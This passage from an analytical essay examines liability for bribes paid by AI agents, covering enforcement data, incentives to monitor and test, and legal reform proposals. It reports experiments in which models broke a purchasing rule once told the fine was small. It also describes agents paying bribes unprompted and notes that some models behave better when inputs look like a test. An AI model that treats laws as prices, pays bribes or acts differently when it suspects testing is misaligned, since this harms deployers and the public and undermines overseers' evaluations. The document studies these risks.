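Under a fixed fine, the importer would install the payment block and leave the logs unread. That is a poor result because the block can't stop an approved broker from hiding a bribe in an invoice. With the reduction, the importer does best by using both safeguards, as long as monitoring is cheap.

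In this example, monitoring lowers the expected penalty only if the reduction is more than 60%. The threshold rises to about 70% for an importer that also counts the profitable bribes it would lose, at $52,000 each. An even larger reduction may be necessary to make the importer report a bribe it has already found. Keeping quiet carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, or $100,000 on average, while reporting the bribe and getting 75% off means a certain fine of $250,000. This helps to explain why the Justice Department, in its 2026 enforcement policy, offers to drop the case altogether for companies that report in time. Discovery may be more likely with an AI agent, because the builder or developer may have its own copy of the logs. If the chance of discovery is above 25%, reporting is cheaper even with only 75% off.

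Monitoring an AI agent also works differently from monitoring a clerk. A clerk who knows that somebody reads the logs could lose their job and perhaps their freedom, but an AI agent has neither to lose. A warning about a human auditor did little to stop some of the models in Ozer and Nti's coding experiment. If monitoring left the bribery rate at 2%, the expected penalty would be $2,500 even with the reduction, which is more than with no monitoring. However, an importer that catches one bribe can change the agent's permissions for every later shipment. If it noticed half of all bribes, the agent would pay an average of two by the time it was caught, instead of ten in a year.

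All these figures depend on a court convicting the importer. In the unprompted case it probably wouldn't, under either the FCPA or section 7 of the UK Bribery Act, so the expected fine for bribery is close to zero with or without safeguards. The importer's main legal reason to block suspicious payments is then its duty as a listed company to keep reasonable accounting controls, and that duty matters little in practice unless the SEC enforces it.

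### How often US authorities punish bribery

The SEC has almost stopped bringing FCPA cases. In 2024 it was still settling them, including one with Moog for about $1.7 million. Jaeger, writing in *Compliance Week*, found that the SEC's list of FCPA cases has none for 2025, the first empty year since 1999. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) counts none in 2026 as of 16 July. The SEC settled one bribery-related case in that period, but according to Miller & Chevalier, the charges were for misleading bond investors and did not rely on the FCPA. The defendants, Gautam and Sagar Adani, agreed to pay $6 million and $12 million respectively without admitting the allegations.

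The Justice Department has also slowed down. Gibson Dunn counts 164 FCPA actions by the department and the SEC in 2017–20 and 96 in 2021–24, or 24 a year in the later period. In 2025 there were eight, all from the Justice Department. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* calls this the lowest level of announced enforcement since the firm began tracking it in 2010.

Few of these cases end with a company paying anything. The Justice Department resolved two corporate cases in 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026), and two more by 17 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Agricultural Company Enters Into $10M FCPA Resolution* (2026).

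| Company | Year | Bribes | What the company paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty Mutual | 2025 | About $1.47 million | $4.7 million in profits, no fine |
| TIGO Guatemala | 2025 | Monthly cash payments to legislators | $60 million fine and $58.2 million forfeiture |
| Balt | 2026 | About $602,000 | About $1.2 million in profits, no fine |
| Scoular | 2026 | More than $400,000 | $9.8 million penalty and $0.4 million forfeiture |

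Customs brokers for Scoular, an agricultural company, bribed Mexican officials. The Justice Department's *Agricultural Company to Pay Over $10M to Resolve Foreign Bribery Case* says that Scoular avoided more than $6.5 million in fees and costs, or roughly $6.1 million after paying the bribes. The company had not reported itself in time, but prosecutors took 25% off the bottom of the fine range for its cooperation and reforms. Its total bill was about $10.2 million. For a company that knew these sums in advance, the scheme would have been profitable on average as long as the chance of punishment was below about 60%. This estimate leaves out legal fees and damage to the company's reputation, but 60% is far higher than any plausible chance of getting caught.

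Liberty Mutual and Balt gave up only their profits from the bribes. This strongly encourages companies to report bribes but does little to deter them from paying, because a company that only returns its profits when caught comes out ahead on average unless it is always caught. With human staff, the threat of prison adds some deterrence. Carl Zaglin, chief executive of a Georgia company that sold tactical gear to the Honduran police, received an eight-year sentence in December 2025. But if an AI agent pays a bribe unprompted, probably nobody will go to prison.

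The fall in the number of cases may also have made bribery profitable for the importer. A 2% chance of a bribe worth $52,000 to the company gives it an average gain of $1,040 per shipment. If the chance of punishment fell in line with the case count, from 10% to about 3.3%, the expected penalty would drop from $2,000 to about $670, which is less than the gain. However, 2025 was unusual because of the four-month pause in enforcement, and a bribe paid now could lead to charges under a later administration. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes a sales manager who pleaded guilty in October 2026, more than 14 years after his employer had settled.

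### When the AI agent weighs the fine

An AI agent that knows about a fine can, like a company, compare the expected fine with the money saved by breaking the rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, with 12 models acting as a purchasing assistant at a fictional company. An employee wanted toner cartridges, and a state regulation required the company to buy from a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. In some versions, the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected fine is $480, far less than the $2,400 saving.

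When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the 12 models chose a certified supplier every time. Adding the small fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini went back to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, as Becker's model would predict. But Becker's model can't explain why a small fine had a worse effect than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they treated the fine as a price.

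The paper's introduction overstates the results when it says that information about penalties reduced compliance in all the models. Under the commanding version of the rule, five models still complied every time when told about the small fine. Some of the smaller drops, such as Llama 4 Maverick's from 100% to 96%, could easily be due to chance, because each combination had at most 25 usable runs. The effect was more common when the prompt only mentioned that a regulation existed. Half the models then complied less when told about the small fine, and Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance fell from 60% to 8%.

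In the weakly worded version, telling the agents that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%. But when the employee said the purchase was urgent, the same kind of pressure a shipment stuck at a port creates, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to obey all laws regardless of what the user asked brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%.

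The models may follow a ban on bribery more strictly than a rule about toner. Still, the agent's instructions should probably ban bribes outright, without mentioning the size of the fine or the odds of an audit. The managers need those figures to decide how much to spend on safeguards, but the agent doesn't.

### Which company can prevent bribes most cheaply

A fine on the importer does not directly improve the model or the scaffold, which other companies control. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in the 1970s that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. A bribe that nobody prompted the agent to pay is close to an accident, although bribery is normally deliberate.

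Suppose a developer could retrain its model for $1 million and save 10,000 deployers $300 each in expected penalties and investigation costs. The total saving is $3 million, so the retraining is worth doing. But no single deployer would pay for it, and the developer would lose money unless it recovered at least $100 per deployer through avoided liability or higher prices.

Neither higher prices nor liability is certain to reward developers for building safeguards. A developer could charge more for a safer model, but customers can't easily check that it pays fewer bribes. They also have little reason to pay more for it if bribes don't cost them anything. When the importer's agent pays an undetected bribe, the importer is $52,000 better off and the foreign treasury bears the loss. Liability is no more reliable, because even under California's AB 316, a claimant needs a separate legal basis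 for suing the developer.

The builder can add a payment block at a lower cost than its customers can. If building one into a product with 200 customers costs $50,000, that is $250 per customer, whereas each customer might have to spend $10,000 to build its own. The importer can provide another safeguard, an accurate list of approved payees, at the lowest cost because it knows which brokers and port authorities it uses. If a manager orders the bribe, the manager is the one who could most easily have prevented it.

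Calabresi's test therefore points to different companies in different cases, and making one company pay for everything would leave the other two with little reason to take care. The value of each safeguard also depends on the others. If every deployer already had a payment block that stopped nine bribes in ten, the developer's $1 million fix would save each deployer only about $30, or $300,000 in total, and would no longer be worth making. A court that asked only whether the developer could have fixed its model would overlook whether the fix was worth its cost.

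### The incentive not to test

A developer has to test its model to know whether a fix is worthwhile, but the results may be used against the developer. Krook writes that internal tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and audits could all be evidence that a developer knew its model might commit crimes.

These rules could make it cheaper for a developer not to test its model. Suppose a developer suspects its model pays bribes and faces a possible $10 million negligence claim. If it releases the model untested, it has a 5% chance of losing, for an expected cost of $500,000. If it spends $20,000 on tests and they reveal bribes, its chance of losing rises to 20% unless it makes a $1 million fix. Testing and fixing would cost $1.02 million, so the developer would do better not to test. But if courts treated the lack of testing as careless in itself, the untested developer's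 chance of losing might rise to 15%. Not testing would then have an expected cost of $1.5 million, and the developer would do better to test and fix.

The criminal law of bribery gives developers little reason to test their models for bribery or to avoid testing, because neither knowing a model's bribery rate nor skipping the tests would normally make the developer guilty. It affects the importer's manager more. A manager who finds a bribe in the agent's logs has to stop the agent or risk authorising the next bribe, while one who never opens them is usually negligent at most. A manager with the time and authority to act on the logs can read them safely, but an overworked manager may prefer not to look.

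One remedy would be to keep test results out of court, but that would deprive claimants of some of their best evidence, and a developer could then find a problem and ignore it without consequences. A better rule would protect only developers that act on their results within a fixed time. Lawmakers could also require tests, although a developer might choose easy ones. Developers already publish some unflattering results in their system cards despite the risk of lawsuits, but they may become more cautious if claimants start to win cases with those results.

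### Making managers or companies answer regardless of fault

Several scholars have proposed rules that would impose liability for bribes nobody intended. Eugene Soltes, who ran the vending machine experiments, told the Harvard Gazette that the most straightforward answer may be to hold the managers who oversee the software responsible for what it does. Managers would then have no reason to avoid reading the software's logs, because they would be responsible for a bribe whether or not they knew about it.

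Soltes also pointed out the main drawback, which is that much of the promised efficiency disappears if a human has to check every decision. At ten minutes per shipment, a company with 500 shipments a year would need about 83 hours of checking, but one with 500,000 would need more than 40 full-time staff.

A more serious problem is that the manager can't retrain the model and may not be able to change the payment tool. Imprisoning someone for a bribe they didn't know about and couldn't have prevented would be unjust, and it would give managers a strong reason to hide any bribes they found. A duty to supervise the agent properly, with civil penalties for neglecting it, would be easier to defend.

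Krook would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks of AI agents and developers strictly liable for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to a society, economy or infrastructure. The rule for users resembles Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable without having been careless. This rule would probably make the importer liable once it was common knowledge that AI agents sometimes pay bribes. The rule for developers would not apply, because an $8,000 bribe is not a systemic risk.

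Strict liability gives the importer a good reason to install a payment block, but it can discourage monitoring, as Arlen showed. Under strict criminal liability, courts would also convict a company that had done everything it reasonably could. Slabe argues that this would weaken the condemnation a criminal conviction is supposed to express, and that US courts mostly accept strict criminal liability only for regulatory offences with modest penalties. These arguments are weaker against civil liability. Slabe is sympathetic to Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI developers strictly liable in tort, particularly where the aim is to compensate victims.

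### Deterring AI agents or making them follow the law

According to Krook, a 2024 article by Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor on what they call "hard AI crime" suggests a new system of punishment, separate from criminal law, to deter AI agents from breaking the law. Krook doubts that this can work, because if the authorities ban one copy of an agent, the user can start another, and if they ban the whole model, they also punish everyone who used it lawfully.

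The toner experiment suggests that Krook is partly wrong about deterrence. Grok and Gemini complied much more often after reading that another company had been fined, even though nobody had punished them. But GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, barely changed, so this kind of deterrence would be least effective on the models that most need it.

It makes more sense to penalize the people and companies behind the system, who have money to lose and can change the agent. A regulator could charge the importer a civil penalty for each bribe without proving that anyone intended it. To make up for undetected bribes, the penalty would have to equal the harm divided by the chance of punishment. With $60,000 in lost duty and a 10% chance, that is $600,000. But a penalty without blame may look like a price, as the fine did at the daycare centres, and a large importer could treat it as a cost of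 fast clearance. A small builder might be unable to pay it.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes regulating the agent's design instead. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and require companies to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. The article contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when they expect no net gain from breaking it. An AI henchman is much like the offender in Becker's model, and Gemini 3 Flash behaved like one when it broke the rule under a small fine and obeyed it under a large one.

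A law-following agent would refuse the manager's order in the instructed case and would not devise a bribe in the unprompted one, so prevention would not depend on a prosecutor detecting anything. But it is hard to prove that an agent follows the law, since tests can miss rare bribes and some models behave better when their inputs look like a test. It is also unclear which law the importer's agent should follow where the FCPA and British law differ, as on facilitation payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government and other high-stakes work, and are unsure when it would be justified elsewhere. They present the requirement as an addition to liability, not a replacement.

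### Extending the failure-to-prevent offence to AI agents

Slabe would create a new corporate offence based on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. They would not have to prove anyone's intent or knowledge. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

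As drafted, the offence fits the developer better than the importer. Releasing a model to the public counts as deploying it, so the developer is covered. The importer deployed the agent but didn't develop it, and the builder could dispute whether adding a scaffold counts as development. The $60,000 in lost duty might also fall below the threshold. To cover the importer, lawmakers would do better to amend section 7 of the Bribery Act so that a payment by a company's AI agent counts as a bribe if the same payment by an employee would.

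With that change, this would probably be the best of the five proposals. It would cover bribes the agent pays unprompted, and the importer could use its payment block, log reviews and test results in its defence. An importer that had never tested its agent would struggle to show that it had been careful, so it would have less reason to avoid testing. Slabe's version would give the developer the same incentive.

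The main weakness is uncertainty about what counts as reasonable. In the earlier example, monitoring raised the expected penalty from $2,000 to $5,000. With an all-or-nothing defence, monitoring is worthwhile only if the importer thinks there is at least a 60% chance that a court will accept its precautions. Official guidance with specific measures, such as approved payee lists and a minimum number of simulated bribe requests, would make the outcome easier to predict, although some companies would then do only what was on the list. A reduced fine for companies that fell slightly short would also help, because they would no longer face the same penalty as companies that had done nothing.

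Slabe accepts that offences of this kind rarely produce convictions and says the aim is to change how companies behave. This works only if companies believe prosecutors will use the offence. In May 2026 the Serious Fraud Office settled a section 7 case with Ultra Electronics over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria, for a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs. The settlement was the office's first deferred prosecution agreement since 2021, according to Miller & Chevalier.
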